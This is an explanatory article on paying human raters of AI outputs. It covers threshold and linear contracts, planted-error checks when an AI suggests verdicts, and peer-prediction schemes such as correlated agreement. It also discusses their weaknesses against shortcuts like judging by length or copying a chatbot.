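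Raising the number of monitored items from 100 to 10,000 cuts the loss by a factor of 100 under a linear contract, but only by a factor of about 14 under a threshold contract. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other contract can improve on the linear contract's rate of 1/n, where n is the number of monitored items.

In one of their simulations, the employer repeats 100 items and pays the bonus if at least 85 pairs of verdicts match. The simulated rater cuts back to judging about 82% of items carefully, which produces about 90 matches on average. That leaves a margin of five matches for bad luck, and the effort of taking any more care would outweigh the gain in expected pay.

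These results leave out the no-fines condition, so the employer in the model can lower base pay until the rater is only just willing to accept the job and earns no rent. When payments can't go below zero, a linear contract pays a coin flipper half of the maximum bonus, and careful raters must earn more than that. In the earlier example with 100 checked items, paying only for right answers beyond the 64th cut the careful rater's rent from $390 to $6. The rater's risk under the linear contract was a standard deviation of $24 on average pay of $480. With a hundred or more checked items, rent probably costs the employer more than risk does, which favours some kind of threshold.

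A threshold also makes effort easier to predict. Liu and colleagues note in their paper on golden questions that a threshold keeps the rater's effort close to a level the employer has chosen, whereas under linear pay the result depends on how burdensome the rater finds effort. The bonus for meeting the threshold must still be large enough to make the effort worthwhile.

An employer that doesn't know this cost can experiment. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues had an algorithm try 30 combinations of bonus and threshold over 1,500 rounds, with 100 repeated items in each round. In the last 200 rounds, the employer earned 99.6% of what it would have earned with the best combination. Trying each combination once and keeping the apparent best earned 88.6%. If a single rater were assessed weekly, 1,500 rounds would take almost 29 years, so the method is practical only if the employer can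 pool results from many raters, which requires them to have similar costs.

### When the rater has a good AI assistant

In many rating jobs, an AI model suggests a verdict and the rater approves or corrects it. The previous section described how bonuses for right answers become very expensive as the model improves. Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse and propose a way to avoid it.

Let p be the chance that the AI's suggestion is wrong and s the share of its errors that the rater catches. The final answer is right with probability 1 − p(1 − s). Catching more errors raises this probability in proportion to p, so the bonus for a right answer needed to get the rater to catch a given share is proportional to 1/p. If catching a share s takes effort worth s²/2 dollars per item, the bonus must be s/p. The table shows what it costs to get a rater to catch 80% of the errors, which takes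 32 cents' worth of effort per item.

| AI error rate | Bonus per right answer | Average pay per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $7.84 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.84 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $799.84 |

Nearly all of this money rewards the rater for answers the AI got right by itself.

Yin and colleagues prove a lower limit on pay that rises more slowly for more complicated payments based on accuracy. For a rater who doesn't mind risk, it grows in proportion to log(1/p), where p is the error rate, so it triples instead of rising a hundredfold as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

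The proof assumes that a single payment rule must sustain effort at every error rate. An employer that knows the error rate can do much better by basing pay on large batches. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of items, so a batch of 1,000 contains about ten errors. After the rater's corrections, the employer counts the remaining errors and pays $80 for each one fewer than ten. A rater who catches 80% of the errors leaves about two and earns about $640, or 64 cents an item. A rater who copies the AI's answers earns about $100 on average, because some batches happen to contain fewer than ten errors. But the employer must learn the right answer to all 1,000 items. It must also know the error rate accurately, because copying the AI would earn about $400 if the true rate were 0.5%.

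Natural errors are too rare to serve as tests, so Yin and colleagues suggest planting some. With probability ρ, the employer replaces the AI's suggestion with one it knows to be wrong and pays a bonus b if the rater corrects it. The rater's reward for checking then depends on ρ rather than p. With the same cost of effort, the rater catches a share s = ρb of the errors. If the employer plants errors in 5% of items, a bonus of $16 leads the rater to catch 80% of them, and average pay is 0.05 × 0.8 × $16 = 64 cents an item, however good the AI is. The employer gets the same result as with the large batches but needs to know the answers to only 50 items in every 1,000.

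The planted errors must look natural. The employer can reuse the AI's past mistakes that someone has since corrected. These are hard to recognise as tests because they are real AI errors, but a good model produces few of them. The employer can also alter the AI's output deliberately to create as many errors as it wants, but these may look artificial. If a rater comes to put the chance that an ordinary item is a test at only 80% of the true rate, the share of errors caught in the example drops from 80% to 64%. If raters can recognise every planted error before doing any work, they have no reason to check anything else.

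When there are only two possible answers, a rater can correct all the planted errors by reversing every suggestion without looking, a strategy the model omits. In the example, this earns 80 cents an item for no effort, while careful checking earns 32 cents after the cost of effort. Nearly all the reversed labels would be wrong. To prevent this, the employer also has to plant suggestions it knows are right and cut the bonuses of raters who reverse them. The problem is smaller in tasks such as proofreading, where a rater can't correct a mistake without finding it.

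Yin and colleagues tested the scheme by simulating raters on two datasets, a survey about the 2020 American presidential election and a set of protein measurements. Combining planted errors with a method for choosing which items to send to humans reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on the survey and 70% on the protein data. The combination still beat the alternatives on the survey when the simulated raters responded to pay only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected. Because the raters otherwise followed the model, these results show what the scheme could save if people behave roughly as the theory assumes, but they aren't evidence that people behave that way.

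### When the check itself can be wrong

So far the employer has known the right answer to every item it pays on. Often it has only an imperfect indication of the right answer, such as a second opinion or an automated test that sometimes fails good code. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) studies how to pay an expert in this situation if the expert cares only about average pay and the employer can't impose fines.

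If the evidence is even slightly more likely to favour answer 1 when answer 1 is better, the employer can in principle induce any amount of investigation it could induce if it knew the truth. But the cost can rise without limit as the evidence gets weaker. When there are two possible answers and two possible pieces of evidence, the cheapest contract pays only if the rater's report agrees with the evidence.

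The rater in the earlier example reaches 80% accuracy for a $6 bonus, or $4.80 an item on average, when the employer knows the correct answer. If the employer has only a second opinion that is right 70% of the time, a ten-point gain in the rater's accuracy raises the chance of a match by only four points, so the bonus for a match must be $15. The rater and the second opinion agree 62% of the time, so average pay is $9.30. The effort still costs the rater 90 cents, so the whole increase in pay is rent.

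Xia also shows which evidence is cheaper to use. An automated test might favour answer 1 half of the time when answer 1 is better and 20% of the time when answer 2 is better. By the usual standard in statistics, neither this test nor that second opinion is more informative, because each is more useful for some decisions. But basing pay on the second opinion always costs less. Which is cheaper depends on how far apart the likelihood ratios of the two possible results are, meaning how many times more likely each result is when one answer is better than when the other is. In the example, pay based on the automated test would average at least $10.60.

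The result depends on the errors in the evidence being unrelated to the rater's errors, given which answer is better. This condition is easy to violate when people rate AI outputs. If the rater and the person giving the second opinion both ask the same chatbot, they will agree whether or not the chatbot is right, and the bonus will reward them for asking it. Another rater's verdict could also serve as evidence, but that rater would need a reason to look at the item too.

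## Can raters be paid by comparing their answers when no right answer is known?

Peer prediction has two raters judge the same item and treats each verdict as evidence about the other. Each rater's reason to look at the item must therefore depend on what the other rater is likely to say.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme, called output agreement, pays both raters when their answers match. The ESP Game, a 2004 online game in which pairs of players labelled images, awarded points this way.

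Suppose raters mark chatbot answers as acceptable or flawed and are paid when their marks match. A rater who reads carefully is right 80% of the time. Two careful raters match when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A lazy rater who marks everything acceptable matches a careful one whenever the careful one says "acceptable". If 80% of the answers really are acceptable, that has probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 0.68. Reading the answers therefore earns the rater nothing extra, and leaves the rater worse off if it takes any effort.

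| Answers that are acceptable | Careful rater matches careful peer | Lazy rater matches careful peer | Two lazy raters match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 68% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% | 68% | 74% | 100% |

In the last row, the scheme discourages honesty as well as effort. A rater who finds a flaw in an answer knows that most answers are acceptable and that they may have misread this one. A careful peer has only a 38% chance of also reporting a flaw, so the rater can expect to earn more by calling the answer acceptable. When the answers are evenly split, a rater with a careful peer earns more by working carefully than by being lazy, but both raters earn the most if neither reads the answers.

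### Paying for a prediction of the other rater

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a payment method that gives raters a financial reason to be honest even when they expect to be in the minority. The rater only reports "acceptable" or "flawed". The employer uses that verdict to calculate how likely the peer is to give each verdict, then pays the rater for this forecast with a proper scoring rule.

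Take the case where 80% of answers are acceptable. If a careful rater finds an answer acceptable, the chance that a careful peer will too is 76%. If the rater finds a flaw, that chance falls to 50%. The employer puts whichever number fits the report into the quadratic rule and waits for the peer's verdict. With a top payment of $1, the payments are:

| Rater's report | Peer says "acceptable" | Peer says "flawed" |
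|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 94 cents | 42 cents |
| Flawed | 75 cents | 75 cents |

If the other rater works and tells the truth, a rater who has found a flaw expects 75 cents for reporting it and 68 cents for hiding it. One who has found none expects 82 cents for saying so and 75 cents for inventing one. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, since each rater does best to tell the truth when the other does.

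A careful rater averages 79.8 cents, only 2.3 cents more than one who says "acceptable" without reading. Miller and colleagues prove that multiplying all the payments by a large enough number makes careful rating worth the effort without removing the incentive to report honestly. In this example, if reaching 80% accuracy takes 90 cents' worth of effort, the top payment must be about $40.

The employer must also know how common each kind of item is and how often raters reach each verdict on each kind. If it wrongly believes that half of the answers are acceptable, it reads "acceptable" as a forecast of 68% and "flawed" as a forecast of 32%. Because these forecasts mirror each other, the rule pays one fixed sum for a match and a lower fixed sum otherwise, so the employer is again paying for agreement.

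Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these numbers from past ratings. This is realistic for a company with millions of old ratings of similar items, but less so when the model is new and nobody has catalogued its mistakes. It also requires that the raters worked carefully on those old ratings.

Even if the employer has perfect knowledge, raters can be paid for agreeing without doing the work. If both always say "acceptable", each earns 94 cents. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that when two raters give a yes-or-no verdict on a single item, any scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. A later design for large groups of raters makes honesty pay strictly more than every other equilibrium, but according to *Learning and Strongly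 Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the employer still needs full knowledge of the prior.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) distinguishes two methods that require the employer to know less. The employer can ask raters how they expect others to answer, or compare raters' answers across many similar items.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, took the former route. His method gives a rater's answer a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. In the running example, 80% of careful raters would report a flaw in a flawed answer, but on average they would predict that only 45% would. For an acceptable answer, 80% would say "acceptable", against an average prediction of 71%. The right verdict is more common than predicted in both cases, so raters who give it score well even if they expect to be in the minority.

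The method needs many raters per item, which is affordable for an opinion poll but not for a million pairs of chatbot answers. Raters must also report probabilities, which people often do badly even when honest reports earn them more.

### Subtracting the agreement that laziness would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, compare how often two raters agree on the same item with how often their answers match on different items. Two raters who always say "acceptable" agree equally often in both cases. Careful raters agree more often on the same item, because both respond to its content.

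In the simplest version, the employer scores a rater as follows:

1. It picks an item that both raters judged and gives the rater one point if the verdicts match.
2. It picks another item that the rater judged and a different one that the peer judged.
3. It subtracts one point if the verdicts on those two unrelated items match.

The raters don't know how each item will be used. In the general version, the employer takes several unrelated items from each rater, calculates how often each rater said "acceptable" on them, and subtracts the chance that two people answering at random with those frequencies would match.

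In the running example, a careful rater says "acceptable" on 68% of items. Two careful raters therefore match on unrelated items with probability 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.565, and their average score is 0.68 − 0.565 = 0.115.

| Behaviour | Match on same item | Match on different items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful, 80% of answers acceptable | 0.68 | 0.565 | 0.115 |
| Both careful, 50% of answers acceptable | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
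| One careful, one always says "acceptable" (80% acceptable) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Both always say "acceptable" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both say "acceptable" at random 68% of the time | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0 |

A rater who ignores the items scores zero on average, whatever the peer does. The employer doesn't need to know how common acceptable answers are, because the subtraction corrects for that.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working on every item and reporting honestly is an equilibrium under three conditions:

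- Every rater who works is right more than half of the time.
- Each of a rater's items enters the subtraction equally often.
- No rater can expect weaker peers on some items than on others.

If raters also can't tell items apart before working on them, no equilibrium pays anyone more than the one in which all raters work and report honestly. The only one that pays as much is an odd one in which all raters work and then report the opposite of what they think. The payment per point must be high enough to cover the cost of the work, so the employer needs some idea of that cost.

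Suppose a rater either guesses or spends 90 cents' worth of effort to reach 80% accuracy, and half of the answers are acceptable. Working raises the rater's average score from 0 to 0.18, so a point must be worth at least $5 to cover the effort. Some scores are negative, but under the no-fines condition the employer can't charge the rater for them. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore add one point to every score, which brings average pay to $5.90 an item. An employer that knew the right answers could pay a $3 bonus for each correct verdict, which would average $2.40 an item.

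Paying for the total score over a batch is much cheaper. Suppose the employer pays $7 a point for the total over 100 shared items, and nothing if the total is negative. A careful rater earns about $126 for effort that costs $90. A rater who always says "acceptable" earns about $20 by luck if the peer is careful, and nothing if the peer does the same.

The effort here is all-or-nothing, as in Dasgupta and Ghosh's main model. When raters can adjust their effort smoothly, a new problem appears. If the two raters put in efforts e₁ and e₂, and a share π of the answers is acceptable, the average score is

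8 × e₁ × e₂ × π(1 − π).

The reward for one rater's effort is therefore proportional to the other rater's effort. With the cost curve 10e² and evenly split answers, a payment of B dollars per point makes each rater's best effort B/10 times the peer's. As under the quadratic rule with a known answer, effort shrinks towards zero if B is below 10 and rises to its limit if B is above 10, so no payment settles both raters at 80% accuracy. A cost curve that rises faster, for example in proportion to e³, would avoid this problem, but an employer rarely knows the curve's shape.

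Under this formula, even careful raters score very little when nearly all items have the same right answer. If 99% of a model's answers are acceptable, two careful raters score only 0.007 on average, and a point must be worth about $126 to justify the same effort. Comparing raters removes the need for an answer key but, like bonuses for right answers, becomes very expensive as the model improves.

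Lazy agreement is still an equilibrium under this scheme, though it no longer pays well. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that the employer can eliminate it by including some trusted raters who always work, even if they are few and the employer doesn't know who they are. But the fewer trusted raters there are, the more the employer must pay per point. If everyone else is lazy and only 5% of peers are trusted, a rater who starts working raises their score by 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009 an item. At $7 a point, that is worth 6 cents, far less than the 90 cents the effort costs them. The employer would have to pay $100 a point to make working worthwhile from the start.

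### Grades and other answers with several options

With only two possible verdicts, raters either agree or disagree. On a graded scale, they can also nearly agree. Suppose raters grade answers as bad, mediocre or good. For each pair of grades, take the probability that two honest raters give that pair on the same item, and subtract the probability that they give it on two unrelated items. The results might look like this:

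| | Peer: bad | Peer: mediocre | Peer: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad** | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.08 |
| **Mediocre** | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| **Good** | −0.08 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

A positive number means that the two grades go together more often than chance would produce. Every row and column adds up to zero.

If the employer rewards only exact matches, honest raters' score is the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.18. But a rater who finds an answer mediocre gains by calling it bad, because that opinion is more strongly associated with a careful peer's "bad" (0.03) than with a careful peer's "mediocre" (0.01). If both raters call every mediocre answer bad, the two 0.03 entries are added to their score, which rises to 0.24, and the employer receives two grades instead of three.

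Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this problem is, using 325,523 assessments that students in 17 online courses made of one another's work. For 104 questions, they tested whether one student giving a certain grade made it less likely that another student would give the same work any different grade. Rewarding exact matches is safe when this condition holds. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five.

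Their solution, **correlated agreement**, gives a point if two raters' grades on the same item form a pair with a positive number in the table, and subtracts a point if their grades on two unrelated items form such a pair. Honest raters score, on average, the sum of the table's positive numbers, here 0.24, and no other way of reporting can earn more. A rater who always gives the same grade averages zero, because every row and column of the table adds up to zero.

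This guarantee, called **informed truthfulness**, means that no combination of strategies earns more than universal honesty, and any strategy that ignores the items earns strictly less. Some dishonest strategies that use the items may earn as much as honesty. In the example, "bad" and "mediocre" have the same pattern of pluses and minuses, so raters who merge them no longer gain, but they still earn the same 0.24 as honest raters. An employer that needs the two grades kept separate has to rely on raters to be honest even though merging pays the same.

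Merging does cost raters money when every grade has its own pattern. This condition holds on a five-point scale where each grade goes only with itself and its neighbours, and it held for about half of the 104 course questions. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no other scheme of this type that uses only the pattern of signs can rule out ties in more cases.

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that an employer using correlated agreement needs to know only which grades are positively correlated, not how strongly. Common sense is often enough to tell. For example, when one rater gives four stars, a peer is more likely than usual to give five. Otherwise, the employer can learn the pattern from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the items into two halves and score each half with the pattern found in the other, so that a rater's reports on an item don't affect the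 pattern used to score it.

With enough items, a rater who answers honestly then earns within a small margin of the best possible score. The number of items needed to guarantee this grows with the cube of the number of grades, so a five-point scale may need about 16 times as many items as a yes-or-no question.

### Scoring written evaluations

Some raters write critiques, and two good critiques of the same answer may not share a sentence. No table can list every possible critique. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) return to Miller and colleagues' idea and have a language model make the forecast.

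Language models assign a probability to any piece of text, given the text before it. The employer shows the model one rater's review, calculates the probability the model gives to a peer's review of the same item, and scores the first rater by the logarithm of that probability. A review that points out a gap in a proof makes a peer's complaint about the same gap more probable, while general praise hardly raises its probability.

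A vague review can still score fairly well by repeating what anyone would know from a glance at the item. So in a second version, the employer also shows the model a synopsis, such as a scientific paper's abstract. Repeating the synopsis then doesn't improve the forecast, so the rater earns credit only for information beyond it.

Raw reviews also differ in style, which can affect the forecast, so Lu and colleagues first had a GPT model rewrite each review as a plain list of judgements. They then calculated the probabilities with Llama 2, whose internal probabilities users can see. For models whose probabilities are hidden, they tried a rougher method. GPT-4 rated how strongly one review supported or contradicted each judgement in the other, from −3 to 3, and they added up the ratings.

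They tested the version without a synopsis on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants and reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. In each test they made one review worse in one of three ways: replacing it with a review of a different restaurant or paper, deleting every other sentence, or deleting every other judgement. They then scored it again against the same peer's review. The average score fell in every test, with both methods of calculation. When they replaced a review with an irrelevant one, the drop was much clearer than when they compared only the star ratings or numerical grades. Individual scores were less reliable, especially on Yelp, where reviews are short and varied. In some Yelp tests, making a review worse raised its score almost half of the time.

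For the ICLR papers, Lu and colleagues also replaced human reviews with reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The last column below is calculated from their averages and standard deviations, assuming the differences follow a bell curve, which they roughly did.

| Version | Replacement written by | Average fall in score | Standard deviation | Chance that the human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
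| Without synopsis | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% |
| Without synopsis | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% |
| With synopsis | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% |
| With synopsis | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% |

The synopsis helps most against the better imitation, but even then the GPT-4 review beats the human one more than a third of the time. An employer would have to average over about 20 reviews to be 95% sure of ranking a human reviewer above GPT-4. This could work for someone who writes critiques every day but not for someone who writes three a year.

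The experiment assumes that the human reviews were the better ones. Much stronger models are now available for calculating the scores and ghostwriting the reviews, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date. The reviewers also weren't paid by the scores, so the results show that the method can detect worse text but not that it makes people write better.

The method's theory requires the language model's forecasts to be close to the true probabilities, which Lu and colleagues call a strong assumption. If they are, careful and honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium. As in the original scheme, this means it is close to a reviewer's best strategy only when the peer is also careful and honest.

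### What a rating job must look like

Comparison payments require two verdicts on at least some items. An employer that normally buys one verdict per item would have to buy twice as many to get two for every item. It can instead give a random tenth of the items to a second rater and multiply the payments on those by ten. This adds the same risk for raters as random checks by an expert. Miller and colleagues note that comparing each rater with several peers and paying the average score reduces this risk but requires more verdicts.

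The items must also look alike before the rater starts work. Suppose half are factual questions, where 90% of the chatbot's answers are acceptable, and half are mathematics problems, where only 10% are. A rater can mark every factual answer acceptable and every mathematics answer flawed without reading them. These ratings match a careful peer's on 74% of shared items, but on only 50% of unrelated items if the employer draws those from the whole pool. The lazy rater therefore scores 0.24, more than the 0.18 for careful work.

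If the employer instead draws the unrelated items from the same category as the shared one, the lazy rater's score falls to zero. But the score for careful work also falls to 0.065, so the payment per point has to be almost three times as large. The employer can make this correction only for categories it knows about.

Paying raters by comparing their answers works only if careful raters agree often enough. There need not be an objectively right answer, because the payments depend only on what raters say. When the verdict is a matter of taste, the incentive is stronger the more raters' tastes coincide. If careful raters split 80 to 20 on every pair of answers, and each answer is equally likely to be the popular one, careful work scores 0.18, the same as with 80% accuracy. If they split 60 to 40, it scores 0.02, and the payment needed for 90 cents' worth of effort rises from $5 to $45 a point.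 Companies that collect preferences are likely to face this problem often, since most pairs were close calls in three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined.

The proofs also assume that raters care about average pay and have no stake in the verdict. A rater who wants one company's chatbot to win a comparison may accept lower pay to help it. Real raters differ in taste, judgement and reliability, but most early schemes treat them as interchangeable, as Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues point out in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*.

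Finally, correlated agreement encourages careful rating only if careful judgements of quality score higher than any shortcut raters could share. Shnayder and colleagues observe that students grading essays could judge them by length instead of quality. Length is easy to see and two raters will rarely disagree about it, so grading by length could earn them more than careful reading.

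## Where do comparison payments fail, and how have they worked on real people?

A rater paid by comparison gains from careful work only if the peer works too. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, in the two-answer model where each answer is equally likely to be the better one, two raters who put in efforts e₁ and e₂ score 2 × e₁ × e₂ on average, so if both are idle, neither gains by starting alone.

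### How sure a rater must be of the others

The rater in the earlier example either guesses or spends 90 cents' worth of effort on an item to reach 80% accuracy. If the peer is careful, that effort raises the rater's average score by 0.18, which is worth $1.26 at $7 a point. A rater who thinks the peer works with probability p therefore expects to gain $1.26 × p, and works only if p is at least 71%. At $10 a point the threshold is 50%, and at $20 it is 25%.

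Effort can collapse under these payments because each rater's reason to work depends on how many others are working. At $7 a point, all the raters on a project have a reason to work if 80% of them are working. If only 60% are, each of those working would do better to stop, and every rater who stops weakens the others' reason to continue. A higher payment makes a collapse less likely, but it never removes the equilibrium in which nobody works.

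*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) reports a similar pattern in simulations. It measures a peer-prediction scheme by how much checking against trusted answers it would take to motivate raters equally well. The schemes did poorly on this measure when all raters put in little effort, because careless peers' reports make a rater's score noisy, but they improved quickly as effort rose. Comparing raters may therefore be more useful for maintaining effort than for raising it when most raters are careless.

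### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Now suppose two raters always pick the longer answer. They always match on a pair they both judge, but only half the time on two unrelated pairs, because the longer answer is equally likely to come first or second. Their score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while two careful raters score 0.18. The subtraction removes only the agreement that raters would reach without looking at the items, so it doesn't remove agreement that comes from comparing lengths.

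Length is a **cheap signal**, a feature that raters can agree on at little cost. Suppose that the longer answer is the better one in 60% of pairs, and that length has nothing to do with careful raters' mistakes. At $10 a point, a rater gains the following per item, after the cost of effort and leaving out the constant that prevents fines:

| | Peer is careful | Peer picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
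| **Rater is careful** | $0.90 | −$0.30 |
| **Rater picks the longer answer** | $0.60 | $5.00 |

Careful work by both raters is an equilibrium, but so is both raters picking the longer answer, which pays more than five times as much. Raising the payment per point widens the gap. Below $7.50 a point, careful work isn't an equilibrium, because a rater with a careful peer would do better by picking the longer answer.

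Raters who consult a chatbot can agree without having to think of the same shortcut themselves. Suppose the chatbot names the better answer 70% of the time, and two raters who ask it separately get the same reply 82% of the time. They score 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, used language models to write summaries.

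A better chatbot makes the problem worse. If it is right as often as a careful rater and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes, a rater who copies it scores as well as one who works carefully, even when the peer is careful. No payment per point can then make the effort worthwhile. An employer that only wanted accurate verdicts could ask the chatbot directly, but one that wants to learn people's tastes or find the chatbot's mistakes needs the raters' own judgments and would be paying for copies of the chatbot's answers.

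*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this weakness affects every scheme that uses only the raters' reports and needs no advance knowledge of how their opinions are related. Whatever pattern of agreement among careful raters the scheme rewards, a signal that takes little effort to observe could show the same pattern. If it does, raters who all report that signal earn the same payment without the effort of careful rating, so every rater prefers that equilibrium.

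The proof shows only that every such scheme fails in some settings. Careful work can still pay best where the available shortcuts produce little agreement. But to rely on this, the employer would have to know which shortcuts its raters have, and these schemes are attractive mainly because they don't require that knowledge.

### When checks work better alone

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two ways to pay raters when an expert can judge some of the items. In both, the employer has the expert check each item with probability p and pays for checked items according to the expert's verdict. For unchecked items, the employer pays a fixed sum in one scheme and pays by comparison with a peer in the other.

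In the earlier example with length, suppose the expert is always right and the employer pays $30 a point. On a checked item, the rater's score is their match with the expert minus their match on unrelated items. Careful work scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and picking the longer answer scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If the employer pays a fixed sum on unchecked items and checks each item with probability p, careful work earns $6 × p more per item than picking the longer answer. Once p reaches 15%, this covers the 90 cents of effort, and each rater does best to work carefully whatever the others do.

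Now suppose that the employer pays for the unchecked items by comparison, also at $30 a point. Two careful raters earn $5.40 each on an unchecked item, and two who pick the longer answer earn $15. Average gains per item are then:

- Careful raters: $9 × p + $5.40 × (1 − p) − $0.90
- Raters who pick the longer answer: $3 × p + $15 × (1 − p)

Careful work becomes the better-paid equilibrium only when p reaches 67%. Adding the comparison more than quadruples the checks the employer needs, because the checks must now also outweigh the reward for agreeing on length. If the employer lowers the comparison payment to $5 a point, the required p falls to 33%, and it approaches 15% as the payment nears zero.

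Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under mild conditions, adding comparison does not reduce the number of checks needed in any scheme of this type they knew of, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme and correlated agreement. They also report that a grading system based only on checks worked well over three years in a large university class.

Their result depends on what the employer wants the checks to achieve. They require careful work to be the best-paid equilibrium. If it only has to be *an* equilibrium, comparison at $30 a point needs no checks, because a rater with a careful peer earns $3.60 more by working than by going by length, for 90 cents of effort. Comparison therefore saves checks for an employer that trusts its raters to settle on careful work, but requires more checks for one that fears they will settle on a shortcut. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also count only the checks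 and treat the payments as free, since they have grades and badges in mind. Counting the money strengthens the case for checks, because paying raters to match a verdict known to be right rewards accuracy more strongly per dollar than paying them to match a fallible peer.

A design by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe, combines the two methods without this problem. It arranges the raters in layers, with experts checking the top layer and the employer comparing everyone else with a rater in the layer above. The checks make the top raters work, so the raters below them have careful peers and do best by working too, and the same holds for each layer further down. In the example with length, $10 a point would be enough for the lower layers (see the first column of the table). But each rater has to know their layer, and the design doesn't help against a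 chatbot that is as accurate as a careful rater.

### Would raters really choose the shortcut?

Designers of comparison payments have tried to make idleness unprofitable. In *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) pay a rater for matching a peer, in inverse proportion to how common the answer is across all items. Suppose careful raters call 68% of answers acceptable and 32% flawed. A match on "acceptable" then earns 1/0.68 = 1.47 points and a match on "flawed" earns 3.13, and the employer subtracts one point from every score. A rater who always says "acceptable" matches a careful peer 68% of the time and averages zero. Radanovic and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, honest work pays at least as much as any other strategy the raters all adopt. There must be enough items, and a rater's opinion must raise the chance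 that a peer holds the same opinion by more than it raises the chance of any other.

That proof, like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, assumes that each rater has only one opinion per item. The guarantee no longer holds once raters can also see an answer's length. On evenly split pairs, two raters who pick the longer answer average 1 point under this payment rule, while two careful raters average 0.36, the same ratio as before.

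Another defence is that strangers can't coordinate. Miller and colleagues expected raters to settle on the honest equilibrium, because raters can hardly communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that honesty typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium in such schemes, and look for ways to make it the obvious choice. The defence is plausible for shortcuts that require a secret agreement, such as calling every third answer flawed. It is weaker for judging answers by their length, which anyone in a hurry might do, and weaker still for asking a chatbot, which many raters already have open.

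### Scoring only what raters add to a chatbot

If the employer can guess the low-effort signal, it can correct for it. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the employer asks a chatbot for a verdict on every item, groups the items by that verdict, and applies correlated agreement within each group. If the raters' chatbot always gave the same replies as the employer's, raters who copied it would give the same verdict on every item in a group. They would then match on unrelated items as often as on shared ones and score zero.

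Real chatbots don't always repeat themselves. Suppose the chatbot leans towards the better answer in 75% of pairs, and each reply departs from that leaning one time in ten. Its replies are then right 70% of the time, and two of them agree 82% of the time, as in the earlier example. If careful raters' mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, the scores are:

| Rater and peer | Ordinary comparison | Comparison within groups |
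|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.18 | 0.151 |
| One copies the chatbot, one is careful | 0.12 | 0.043 |
| Both copy the chatbot | 0.32 | 0.115 |

When the items are sorted, careful work scores higher than copying. If the peer is careful, about $8 a point is now enough to cover the 90 cents of effort, down from $15. But everyone copying is still an equilibrium, and after subtracting effort it pays raters more than careful work does unless a point is worth more than $25.

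Zhang and colleagues tested the method's assumptions on two sets of human labels. One contains 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contains 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each compared by two ordinary labellers and two experts. They also had five language models, including GPT-4, label the same items several times.

Their most demanding assumption was that, within a group, one chatbot reply carries no information about another reply or about a careful person's verdict. This failed even when all the replies came from the same model. A weaker assumption was that, within a group, two people's verdicts are more closely related than two chatbot replies, or than a chatbot reply and a person's verdict. This generally held when the employer and the cheats used the same model. It is enough to handle raters who copy or guess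 on some items and work honestly on the rest. It doesn't cover raters who do the work and then blend their opinion with the chatbot's, though they have already made the effort.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the human labellers with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random, or mostly gave the most common label. The table shows the results for the pairs of chatbot answers. A figure of 0.5 means the method does no better than chance at ranking a human labeller above a cheat, and 1 means it always succeeds.

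| Method | Average result | One trial in ten fell below |
|---|---|---|
| Counting agreements | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Statistical estimate of each labeller's error rates | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Correlated agreement within groups | 0.85 | 0.77 |

On the toxicity labels, the improvement over ordinary correlated agreement was small, from 0.89 to 0.91. Chatbot verdicts on half the items were enough to beat the ordinary method in nearly every test.

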